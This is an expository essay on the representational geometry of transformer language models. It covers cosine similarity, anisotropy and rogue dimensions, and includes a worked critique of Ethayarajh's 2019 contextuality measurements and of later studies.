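# Representational geometry of language models: memorisation, abstraction and the organisation of concepts

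## The vectors inside a language model and how they are compared

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It represents each piece of text as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which it recomputes at each layer. Representational geometry is the study of how these vectors are arranged, including the angles between them, how widely they spread, how many dimensions they fill and what shapes they form. Researchers have used such measurements to draw conclusions about how models handle context, whether they have memorised their training data and how they organise concepts. The vectors often have thousands of dimensions, so nobody can look at their arrangement directly. Researchers therefore rely on a few measures from linear algebra, and their conclusions depend on what can be inferred from those measures.

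### From a sentence to a prediction

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It might split the unfinished sentence "The river bank was" into four tokens, one for each word. It then replaces each token with an integer. These integers have no meaning of their own; as Svozil points out in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025), identifier 7193 is no closer in meaning to 7194 than to 20. Each integer is a row number in the embedding matrix, a table that holds one learned vector of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the four rows to get its starting vectors, called input embeddings. It also needs the order of the words, so it either adds position information to these vectors or supplies it in another way.

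The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, then passes the four vectors through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors with d = 4,096. Each layer has two parts. Attention computes a weighted sum of transformed vectors from several positions, with weights that depend on the text, and in this way it can bring information from "river" to "bank". A feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. Without the normalisation steps, the account by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, comes down to

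xᵢ (after layer l) = xᵢ (after layer l − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output,

where xᵢ is the vector at position i. This vector is the token's representation at that layer, and the running sum at one position is the residual stream.

In GPT-type models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The vector at "bank" can therefore reflect "The" and "river" but not "was". Only the vector at the last position draws on the whole text, and the model makes its prediction from that vector. A second matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the vocabulary held only "muddy", "steep" and "closed", with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the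 probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Removing a transformer's layers helps show what they contribute. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a "zero-layer" transformer, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Given "The river bank was", this model predicts the next token from "was" alone. At best, it can approximate how often each token follows "was" in the training text, so the word "river" has no effect on the prediction.

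### One word, several vectors

Older systems such as word2vec used only the table. They produced static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. Under a model of text that Svozil takes from Arora and collaborators, an ambiguous word's static vector is roughly an average of the vectors for its separate senses, weighted by how often each sense occurs. If the financial sense of "bank" were (1, 0), the riverside sense were (0, 1), and four uses in five were financial, the static vector would be (0.8, 0.2).

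A transformer also begins with one row per token, but it computes a contextual embedding from that row. The two occurrences of "bank" in "central bank" and "river bank" start with the same numbers and can diverge as soon as attention brings in the preceding word. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) showed this for the word "die" in BERT, a transformer that uses context on both sides of a word. The study collected the word's vectors from Wikipedia sentences and projected them onto two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Three meanings of "die" formed three separate clusters, and within one cluster the points were roughly ordered by the number of people dying. This is suggestive, but the distances between the clusters in the original space have to be calculated, because a two-dimensional plot cannot show them.

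### Angles, averages and directions of spread

The basic operation is the dot product: multiply two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) it is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of its dot product with itself, so ‖u‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5, and ‖v‖ is also 5. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths:

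cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) = 24 / 25 = 0.96.

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The vector (−4, 3) has cosine 0 with u = (3, 4), because the products of their components, −12 and 12, add up to 0. Doubling u to (6, 8) does not change its cosine with any other vector, because cosine does not depend on length.

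The design of transformers partly justifies ignoring length when comparing vectors. Most current models normalise a vector before each attention or feed-forward step. Ferrando and colleagues describe the usual version geometrically, as subtracting the average of the vector's own coordinates and then rescaling the result to length √d. Apart from the learned adjustments that follow, vectors that differ only in length therefore enter the next step as the same vector.

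Many studies report the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) computed this distance at each layer between the two vectors for "lamb" in pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", and calculated how much of the variation in human judgements of relatedness the distances explained. The words that indicate the meaning, "marinated" and "friendly", come before "lamb" because in a model that works from left to right, later words cannot affect its vector.

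A cosine depends on where the origin is, so a large part shared by all the vectors can hide the differences between them. For example, the first two of the vectors (12, −9), (8, −11), (11, −8) and (9, −12) point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.96. The average of all four is (10, −10). Mean-centring subtracts this average from each vector, which leaves (2, 1), (−2, −1), (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the cosine of the first two is now −1. Both cosines are correct, but the first compares the original vectors and the second compares how they differ from the average.

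Covariance measures how two coordinates vary together. For the centred points, the variance of the first coordinate is its average square, (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.5, and the second coordinate has the same variance. Their covariance is the average product of the two coordinates, (2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2, which is positive because the coordinates rise and fall together. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the points vary along them. The first is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on. For these points, the first component runs along (1, 1) with variance 4.5, and the second runs along (1, −1) with variance 0.5. The first accounts for 4.5 / 5, or 90%, of the variance, so replacing each point with a single number, its position along (1, 1), would lose only 10% of it.

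Without centring, the same procedure applied to the original four vectors picks out (1, −1), the direction of their average, and assigns it 98% of the total. That direction is at a right angle to the one in which the points differ most.

### Random directions in many dimensions

A cosine as large as 0.1 between two unrelated directions is unremarkable in two or three dimensions, but would be extremely unlikely in 4,096 dimensions.

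The cosine between a fixed vector and a random direction in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. To see why, suppose both vectors have length 1. We can rotate the axes so that the first lies along the fixed vector, which changes no angles. The cosine is then the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 1/d. The standard deviation is 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.1 in a hundred, and 1/64, or about 0.016, for d = 4,096. A cosine of 0.016 means an angle within one degree of a right angle.

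Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derive the full distribution of the angle θ between two random vectors in d dimensions. Its density is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2), which peaks at 90 degrees and narrows as d grows. Deviations from 90 degrees, suitably rescaled, approach a normal distribution. Under this approximation, a cosine of 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions lies 6.4 standard deviations from the mean, and the chance of a cosine at least that far from the mean is below one in a billion.

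A space of d dimensions can hold at most d exactly perpendicular directions, but the number grows exponentially with d if small overlaps are allowed. Svozil also describes the interference that these overlaps cause. Suppose a vector h = au + bv stores two quantities, a and b, along directions u and v of length 1. Reading off a by taking the dot product of h with u gives a + b(u · v), and the second term is called cross-talk. With k quantities of similar size along random directions, the typical cross-talk is about √(k/d) times the size of one quantity, which is 0.16 times for 100 quantities in 4,096 dimensions. Storing more properties than there are dimensions is called superposition.

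All of this assumes that directions are spread evenly over the sphere. The vectors in trained models often aren't, a condition called anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that two random words in GPT-2's last layer have a cosine of almost 1 on average. So 1/√d is the right baseline for random directions, but interpreting the cosine between two words also requires the average cosine for random pairs of words from the same layer.

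### Presence, arrangement and use

A regularity in a model's vectors might support the claim that they contain certain information, that this information is arranged in a particular way, or that the model uses it to produce its output. These claims need different evidence, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

The standard way to test whether vectors contain information about a property is to train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the vectors. A linear probe multiplies the vector h by a learned matrix and adds a constant. If its predictions hold up on new examples, the property is recoverable from h. However, a probe with enough capacity can do well by learning the labels itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy, a method described in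 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A score of 90% on parts of speech is weak evidence if the probe scores 85% on random labels. Failure is also inconclusive, since the information may be there in a form that the probe cannot extract. Researchers also have to choose the property beforehand, a limitation that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses, so probes mainly find properties that someone thought to look for.

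High probe accuracy shows that properties can be recovered from a model's vectors, but it doesn't show how those properties are arranged. Suppose two properties lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), at a right angle, and we transform the whole space so that the first stays where it is and the second moves to (1, 0.1). The cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.995, but a linear probe can still recover both perfectly if there is no noise, because the transformation can be undone. Claims about arrangement therefore need measurements of angles, distances or components, compared with a suitable baseline.

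To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds in a vector, one has to change the vector during a run and see whether the output changes as predicted. Amnesic probing removes that information by replacing the vector h with h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w, where w is the probe's direction. For h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 1), the result is (−0.5, 0.5), whose dot product with w is 0, so this probe can no longer tell examples apart. Activation patching takes a vector, or its component along the probe's direction, from a run on one text and inserts it into a run on another. If the output shifts towards that of the first text, the inserted part carried information that the model uses. Both methods have limits. Barez and colleagues note that erasure can damage other information, and that an unchanged output does not prove the model ignores the erased information, because it may hold a second copy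 elsewhere.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether models use the information that probes can recover from their vectors. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which a closing bracket must match the latest one still open. Probes could recover the depth of nesting, but deleting the directions that encoded depth did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. The models may still use depth, since further interventions in the same paper suggest that the depth and distance directions help to compute where attention goes. The evidence is also limited because the models are tiny and the task favours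 looking up a single token.

A small cosine distance between two vectors from a model's late layers is poor evidence that the model treats them alike. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared the vectors for different senses of ambiguous words in three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The vectors for two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer again towards the end, where the predictions for the next token differed most. Scott et al. also swapped vectors between sentences and concluded that the late ones still determine the output. I would give the swapping result less weight as evidence about word senses, because one of the pairs is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". A left-to-right model has processed identical text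 by the time it reaches "bank", so its vectors there are identical and swapping them does nothing.

### Memorisation, abstraction and the organisation of concepts

Memorisation means storing information about particular training examples beyond what could be predicted from the general pattern in the data. For example, a model that completes a particular person's telephone number has memorised it. Abstraction means representing something that many examples share in a form that carries over to new ones, as when a model forms the correct plural of an invented noun.

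A network can hold memorised answers and a general method at the same time, and its behaviour may not reveal the mixture. Barez and colleagues discuss small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. These networks fit their training examples early, but their accuracy on new sums stays near chance for a long time and then rises sharply. Measurements inside the networks show that a general method for addition develops gradually throughout that plateau, alongside the memorised answers, so anyone judging by test accuracy alone would think the method formed much later than it did.

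Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. "Financial institution" is a concept, whereas the word "bank" is a label that several concepts share. A model may also have concepts that people have no name for. The organisation of concepts refers to which concepts lie close together, what angles their directions form, and whether a family of related concepts forms a line, a curve or some other shape.

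## Ethayarajh's 2019 measurements of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2

In a 2019 paper on ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, Kawin Ethayarajh asked whether a word's vectors group by sense or vary with each context. Ethayarajh illustrated the question with the word "mouse" in a post for the Stanford AI Lab. A transformer computes a new vector for "mouse" in every sentence, but those vectors could still fall into two tight groups, one for the animal and one for the computer device, or they could vary with every sentence, with no fixed set of senses behind them. Researchers still use the paper's measures and repeat its best-known result, that a fixed vector explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors, though this result is hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers.

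Ethayarajh tested 12-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2, which are both transformers. ELMo is an older design with two hidden layers of LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time, some forwards and some backwards. The study also included each model's input embeddings as layer 0. The sentences came from the SemEval Semantic Textual Similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, public tests in which programs judge how close two sentences are in meaning. The same words appear in different contexts in these sentences. For example, one sentence is about a dog running on a road, and another is about a dog trying to get some bacon. Ethayarajh kept only words that appeared in at least five different contexts.

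### Three measures and their baselines

Suppose a word w occurs in n contexts, and a given layer represents these occurrences by the vectors x₁, …, xₙ. The word's self-similarity is the average cosine over all pairs of different occurrences:

SelfSim(w) = 1/(n² − n) · Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ cos(xⱼ, xₖ).

If "dog" occurs three times and the cosine similarities between pairs of its vectors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its self-similarity is their mean, 0.8. A word that had the same vector in every context would have a self-similarity of 1.

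Intra-sentence similarity compares the different words of one sentence. For a sentence s with n words, let s̄ be the mean of their vectors. Then

IntraSim(s) = (1/n) · Σᵢ cos(s̄, xᵢ).

A model could crudely make its vectors depend on context by pulling all the words in a sentence towards one point. Self-similarity would then be low and intra-sentence similarity high.

Maximum explainable variance, or MEV, is meant to give the best result that a static embedding could achieve. Put the n vectors of a word side by side as the columns of a matrix, and let σ₁, σ₂, … be the singular values of this matrix, from largest to smallest. The square σ₁² is the most that projections onto a single direction can contribute to the vectors' total squared length, and Σσᵢ² is that total. So

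MEV(w) = σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

is 1 when all the vectors lie on one line through the origin and small when they point in many directions.

These numbers mean little without a baseline. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word with a self-similarity of 0.95. If the average cosine between random words is 0, the word's vectors hardly depend on context. But if that average is 0.99, the word's vectors are less alike than those of unrelated words, so context must affect them strongly. The paper therefore subtracts a baseline from each measure, separately for every layer. For self-similarity and intra-sentence similarity, the baseline is the average cosine between random words from different contexts. For MEV, it is the share of variance that one direction explains in a random collection of word vectors.

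Subtracting the baseline means that if the baseline is 0.99, no word can have an adjusted self-similarity above 0.01. A layer where all vectors point in almost the same direction will therefore look highly context-specific, regardless of how the model uses context.

### How the vectors varied with context

The most surprising finding was the baseline, the average cosine between two random words. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose to almost 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo also generally became more anisotropic in higher layers, though there were exceptions. BERT's last layer, for example, was less anisotropic than the one before it. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its letters alone, had a baseline close to 0. Ethayarajh concluded that anisotropy is inherent to making vectors depend on context, or at least a by-product of it. However, the comparison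 of layers shows only that anisotropy and dependence on context occur together, and later work found that a few coordinates dominate such cosines.

Adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. GPT-2 had the lowest values, and its last layer was almost maximally context-specific. That extreme value follows largely from the subtraction, since the baseline in that layer was close to 1. The general trend has better support, because Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, found it with a method that avoids the problem. They split the average squared length of all vectors in a layer into three parts:

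Q = M + V_B + V_W,

where M is the squared length of the overall mean, V_B is the spread of the words' own means around the overall mean, and V_W is the spread of each word's occurrences around that word's mean. They computed these for about 12 million vectors from BERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and GPT-2, in two sizes each. The ratio V_W / (V_B + V_W) rose with depth in every model. A direction shared by all the vectors cannot produce this rise, since the ratio leaves out M.

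Stopwords, common function words such as "the", "of" and "to", had among the lowest self-similarities. These words have few senses but occur in many different contexts, so Ethayarajh inferred that the variety of contexts, more than the number of senses, drives the variation in a word's vectors. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira give a consistent example from BERT's sixth layer, where the vectors for the stopword "once" have a variance of 254.2 around their mean, compared with 81.1 for "winked".

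The three models differed in how similarly they represented words in the same sentence. In ELMo, the words' vectors became more similar in upper layers. In BERT, they became less similar but stayed more similar than those of random words, and in GPT-2 they were about as similar as those of random words. Ethayarajh interpreted the BERT pattern as a subtler use of context, since words in the same sentence need not have similar meanings.

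The size of these gaps is hard to interpret because the measure compares each word with a sentence mean that includes that word, while the baseline compares pairs of words. For n vectors of equal length with an average pairwise cosine of c, the intra-sentence similarity is √(c + (1 − c)/n). Ten mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length would therefore score 0.32 against a baseline of 0. The adjusted values for ELMo and BERT were above 0.20 in all layers but one, but unrelated words could also produce values that high. GPT-2's adjusted value near 0 is lower than the formula predicts for unrelated words with vectors of equal length. A few very long vectors might explain this by pulling the sentence mean away from the other words.

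Ethayarajh also made static embeddings from the contextual vectors, representing each word by the first principal component of its vectors across contexts. On nine standard tests of word similarity, analogies and categories, the components from BERT's first layer beat two other static embeddings, the widely used GloVe on seven tests and FastText on six. On SimLex-999, which compares similarity scores with human ratings, they scored 0.315 against GloVe's 0.194. Components from upper layers did worse, and those from GPT-2 beat GloVe on only one of the nine tests.

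### The claim that a static vector explains less than 5%

After adjustment, the average MEV was below 5% in every layer of all three models. The unadjusted values were also below 5% in ELMo and BERT, and around 30% in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2. Ethayarajh concluded that a static embedding would be a poor replacement for contextual ones even in the best case, and that models do not assign each word one of a finite number of sense vectors. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) still cites the below-5% figure for BERT as an established result.

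These unadjusted values conflict with the cosines. Take n vectors of length 1 with an average pairwise cosine of c, and let m be their mean. Multiplying out ‖m‖² gives n products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and n² − n products of different vectors, which average c. So

‖m‖² = [n + (n² − n)c] / n² = c + (1 − c)/n.

Now project the vectors onto the direction of m. The projections average ‖m‖, so their squares average at least ‖m‖². Each vector has a squared length of 1, and the first component captures at least as much as any other direction. Therefore

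MEV ≥ c + (1 − c)/n ≥ c.

In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, random words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, and occurrences of the same word are more similar than that. If all the vectors had the same length, the raw maximum explainable variance (MEV) would therefore be at least 60%, twice the reported figure. Real vectors differ in length, so the lower bound becomes a weighted average of the cosines, with each pair weighted by the product of its two vectors' squared lengths. A raw MEV of 30% would require the longest vectors to point in unusually different directions.

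In ELMo's input layer, every occurrence of a word has the same vector, so a single direction accounts for all of them and the MEV must be 100%. Yet Ethayarajh reports an average below 5% for all layers of ELMo, apparently including this one.

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's figures for BERT allow a direct comparison. In the sixth layer, the vectors for "once" have an average squared length of 494.1, and the squared length of their mean accounts for 239.9 of it, or 49%. For "winked", the mean accounts for 404.5 out of 485.6, or 83%. The first component captures at least as much as the direction of the mean, so the formula must give at least 49% for "once" and 83% for "winked". The two studies used different versions of BERT and different texts, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of ten times or more.

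A likely explanation is that the calculation subtracted each word's mean vector at some point, although the printed formula has no such step. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) describes this step, called centring, as critical but often ignored or played down. In the earlier example of four vectors, centring turned the first component by a right angle. A program that found the direction without centring but measured the variance around the mean would report 10% for those vectors instead of 90%.

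The benchmark results also suggest that the mean matters. If the mean were removed, a word's first principal component would reflect only how its contexts differ, which seems an unlikely basis for beating GloVe. If the mean were kept, the component would be close to the word's average vector. Wang, Dong and Shang (2021), in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"*, compared the average with the first principal component for the tokens of a sentence and found an average cosine of 0.9994 in BERT's last layer on news text. They used whole sentences and random mixtures of tokens, so the result applies to the occurrences of a single word only by analogy. If it does apply, the vectors that beat GloVe were roughly averages, and much of what BERT represents about a word remains after averaging over contexts.

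This arithmetic uses only published averages and does not establish an error in the paper. But if the calculation did remove the mean, the 5% figure leaves out what a static vector captures best, so it cannot support the conclusion that static embeddings would be poor replacements. The 83% for "winked" is not a good general answer either, because it includes whatever part of the mean all words share. A fairer measure would be V_B / (V_B + V_W), the share of variance around the overall mean that comes from differences between words. This share falls with depth.

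Suppose a word had k equally common senses, each with one fixed vector, and these vectors were all at right angles. The MEV would be 1/k without centring and 1/(k − 1) with it, so a value below 5% would require more than 20 senses. If the 5% is a true MEV of either kind, it counts against a model that simply looks up one of a few sense vectors. But a model could still produce a new vector for each context and keep the senses in loose, separate groups. As an earlier example showed, BERT's vectors for "die" form three clusters by meaning but vary within each cluster.

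### Measurements of later models

Some much newer models also have high cosine similarities between random words. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measured them in five families of multilingual models, including BLOOM and XGLM. The average exceeded 0.85 in the middle layers of every model, although in XGLM-4.5B it also dipped to 0.57 partway through the network.

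The steady rise towards the top is less general. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, found it in BERT, but in Sheared-Llama and Llama 2 the average cosine jumped in the second layer, fell back, stayed fairly level through the middle layers and rose again near the end. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the vectors at the last position of different prompts and found an average cosine of around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 in a Pythia model, with little change across the layers before the last. The choice of pairs matters, as the same paper notes that an earlier study of Llama found cosines that rose with depth when it compared tokens within the same prompt, which influence one another through attention.

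Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, a single-author preprint, compared the input embeddings of six recent models with between 135 million and 671 billion parameters:

| Model | Average cosine of pairs | Length of the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
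| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has an unusually long mean embedding vector. Shravan describes the model as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next one, excluding SmolLM2. But the length of the mean depends on the scale of the embeddings, while cosines do not, and GPT-OSS-120B ranks only fourth by average cosine. If all the vectors in a model's embedding table had the same length, the average cosine would be roughly the square of the ratio of the mean's length to that common length. This gives a typical length of about 98 for GPT-OSS-120B and about 1 for Llama-3.2-1B, so the outlier reflects long embeddings more than a narrow spread of directions. These embeddings have not yet passed through any attention layer, so they correspond to layer 0 in Ethayarajh's study and cannot show how anisotropic the later layers of GPT-OSS-120B are.

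*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that does not depend on scale, the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors. This ratio is 0.22 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.67 for SmolLM2. For vectors of equal length, it is about the square root of the average cosine. Adding the same vector to every point changes both the ratio and the average cosine. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore reports the average cosine alongside IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over the dimensions and does not change under such a shift.

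Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, separate a word's average vector from the effect of context. They centre their data before every measurement and compute each vocabulary token's mean vector at each layer. They could predict how these means change from layer to layer in models from GPT-2 to Qwen3-14B, using only the input embeddings, the model's weights and the average attention from one token to another. They also replaced the actual attention with this average in Pythia models of three sizes, at different points in training. Early in training, the replacement barely changed the models' prediction error, but it began to increase the error around the time the models learned to continue patterns from earlier in the same text. This suggests that how contextual a model is depends on how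 long it has trained as well as on the layer.

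## A few coordinates that dominate cosine similarity

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced Ethayarajh's high average cosines to between one and five of each vector's 768 coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions. Taken alone, the averages seem to show that models squeeze all their vectors into a narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel also argued that the rogue dimensions matter much less to the model's predictions than to the cosine. Later work supports their explanation of the cosines, but the claim about predictions needs qualifying, because some models fail when researchers remove a handful of very large values.

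### One term per coordinate

A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. The first coordinate contributes 100/101 and the second −1/101. If we drop the first coordinate, the cosine similarity is −1.

Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity across 500,000 random pairs of tokens from English Wikipedia. They tested four 12-layer transformers (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) and compared them with the static embeddings word2vec and GloVe. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the average cosine. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied 99% or more. One coordinate also dominates XLNet's last layer, with a mean of 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation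 of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, while the squares of the other 767 coordinates add up to only about 460.

A coordinate can contribute a lot to the average cosine without determining which pairs look similar. If its value were 180 for every token, it would push all the cosines towards 1, but which pairs came out closer would still depend on the other coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore recalculated the cosine of every pair without the largest contributors and correlated the new values with the old ones. The squared correlation, r², is near 1 if the remaining coordinates account for the differences between pairs and near 0 if they do not.

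| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | r² without the top one | r² without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

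In GPT-2's last layer, the top coordinate contributes most of the average cosine similarity but little of the variation between pairs, which depends much more on the next two coordinates. In BERT's layer 11 and XLNet's layer 12, one coordinate largely determines both the average and the variation. The paper also gives r² without the top five coordinates, but in all 52 transformer layers these values are identical, to three decimal places, to those without the top three. They differ for word2vec and GloVe. This looks like a mistake, so I would rely only on the results for removing one and three coordinates.

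Rogue dimensions often take unusual values for full stops and for the first token of a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for pairs of tokens elsewhere. Two tokens can therefore have a high cosine similarity because of their positions in their texts, regardless of their meanings.

### The effect on the model's predictions

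To find out how much the model relies on each coordinate, Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in one of the last four layers. They measured the change in the predicted probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln(P(w) / Q(w)),

where P(w) is the original probability of token w and Q(w) is its probability after the change. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes. If the probabilities of "muddy", "steep" and "closed" moved from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it would be 0.07. They averaged the divergence over 10,000 predictions and compared each coordinate's share of the total with its share of the cosine.

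In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had a negligible share of the effect on predictions, so cosine weights the coordinates very differently from these models. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. The models may still need these rogue dimensions despite their small share. A coordinate with ten times the effect of each of the other 767 would have only 1.3% of the total, and according to the paper, removing a rogue dimension often changes the predictions more than removing an ordinary one.

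### Standardisation

Standardisation puts all coordinates on the same scale. It subtracts each coordinate's mean μ over a large sample of tokens and divides by its standard deviation σ, so x becomes (x − μ)/σ. Suppose the first of two coordinates has mean 100 and standard deviation 50, and the second has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The vectors (150, 1) and (150, −1) have a cosine of 0.9999. Subtracting the means leaves (50, 1) and (50, −1), whose cosine is still 0.999. Dividing by the standard deviations gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0.

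Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether standardisation brings cosines closer to human judgements, using 4,577 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. They represented each word by its average vector over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardisation improved agreement in every layer except BERT's early ones, and the last layers then did about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also have very large variance.

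Earlier studies had found that the last layers agree poorly with human ratings, which suggested that these layers lose general word meaning as they specialise in the training task. The improvement after standardisation shows that they still encode it. This evidence applies only to a word's general meaning, because averaging over hundreds of sentences removes most of what is specific to one context.

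The paper's appendix repeats Ethayarajh's analyses with and without the five coordinates that contribute most to the average cosine. Without them, the average cosine of random tokens was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Occurrences of the same word in GPT-2 and XLNet were then clearly more alike than random tokens in every layer, whereas they could look no more alike when all coordinates were included. This undermines Ethayarajh's finding that GPT-2's last layer is almost maximally context-specific.

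Timkey and van Schijndel call anisotropy essentially an artefact of rogue dimensions. This is a slight overstatement, because evenly spread directions would have an average cosine of 0. Rogue dimensions may also affect Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's variance ratios, because a coordinate with a very large variance can dominate those ratios.

### Large values that models need

The main objection to discarding rogue dimensions is that the model's predictions may depend on them. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates with unusually large learned scales and offsets in the normalisation step that ends each BERT layer. They found two in the standard 12-layer BERT. Zeroing the scales and offsets of these two coordinates in every layer changed only 48 of about 110 million parameters but raised the model's prediction error (cross-entropy) from 2.30 to 4.53.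 Zeroing 48 other scales and offsets raised it only to 2.31.

This result conflicts less with the KL test than it seems to, because Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the coordinates in all 12 layers at once, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel changed a single late layer. When Kovaleva and colleagues changed only the last layer, BERT still performed well, and changing the last two raised the error only to 2.67. Damage from a late change has few remaining layers to spread through.

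BERT could also be trained to work without the two coordinates. Disabling them after fine-tuning lowered its score on a sentence-similarity test by 44.1 points, but no task score fell by more than 2.9 points when they were disabled before fine-tuning. BERT therefore seems to depend on these coordinates because the rest of the network has adapted to them.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested separately whether a model needs its massive activations to be large and whether it needs them to vary. Massive activations are single values at least about 1,000 times the typical size in their layer. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, so a text usually has four of them. The largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. The table shows the results of changing these values in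 one early layer. Perplexity measures prediction error, and accuracy is the average over five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Change to LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |

The model relies on these values being large, but they don't need to vary between texts, so they act like a constant added to every calculation. Subtracting them before comparing words loses nothing relevant, because they can be essential to the model without carrying any information about how two words differ.

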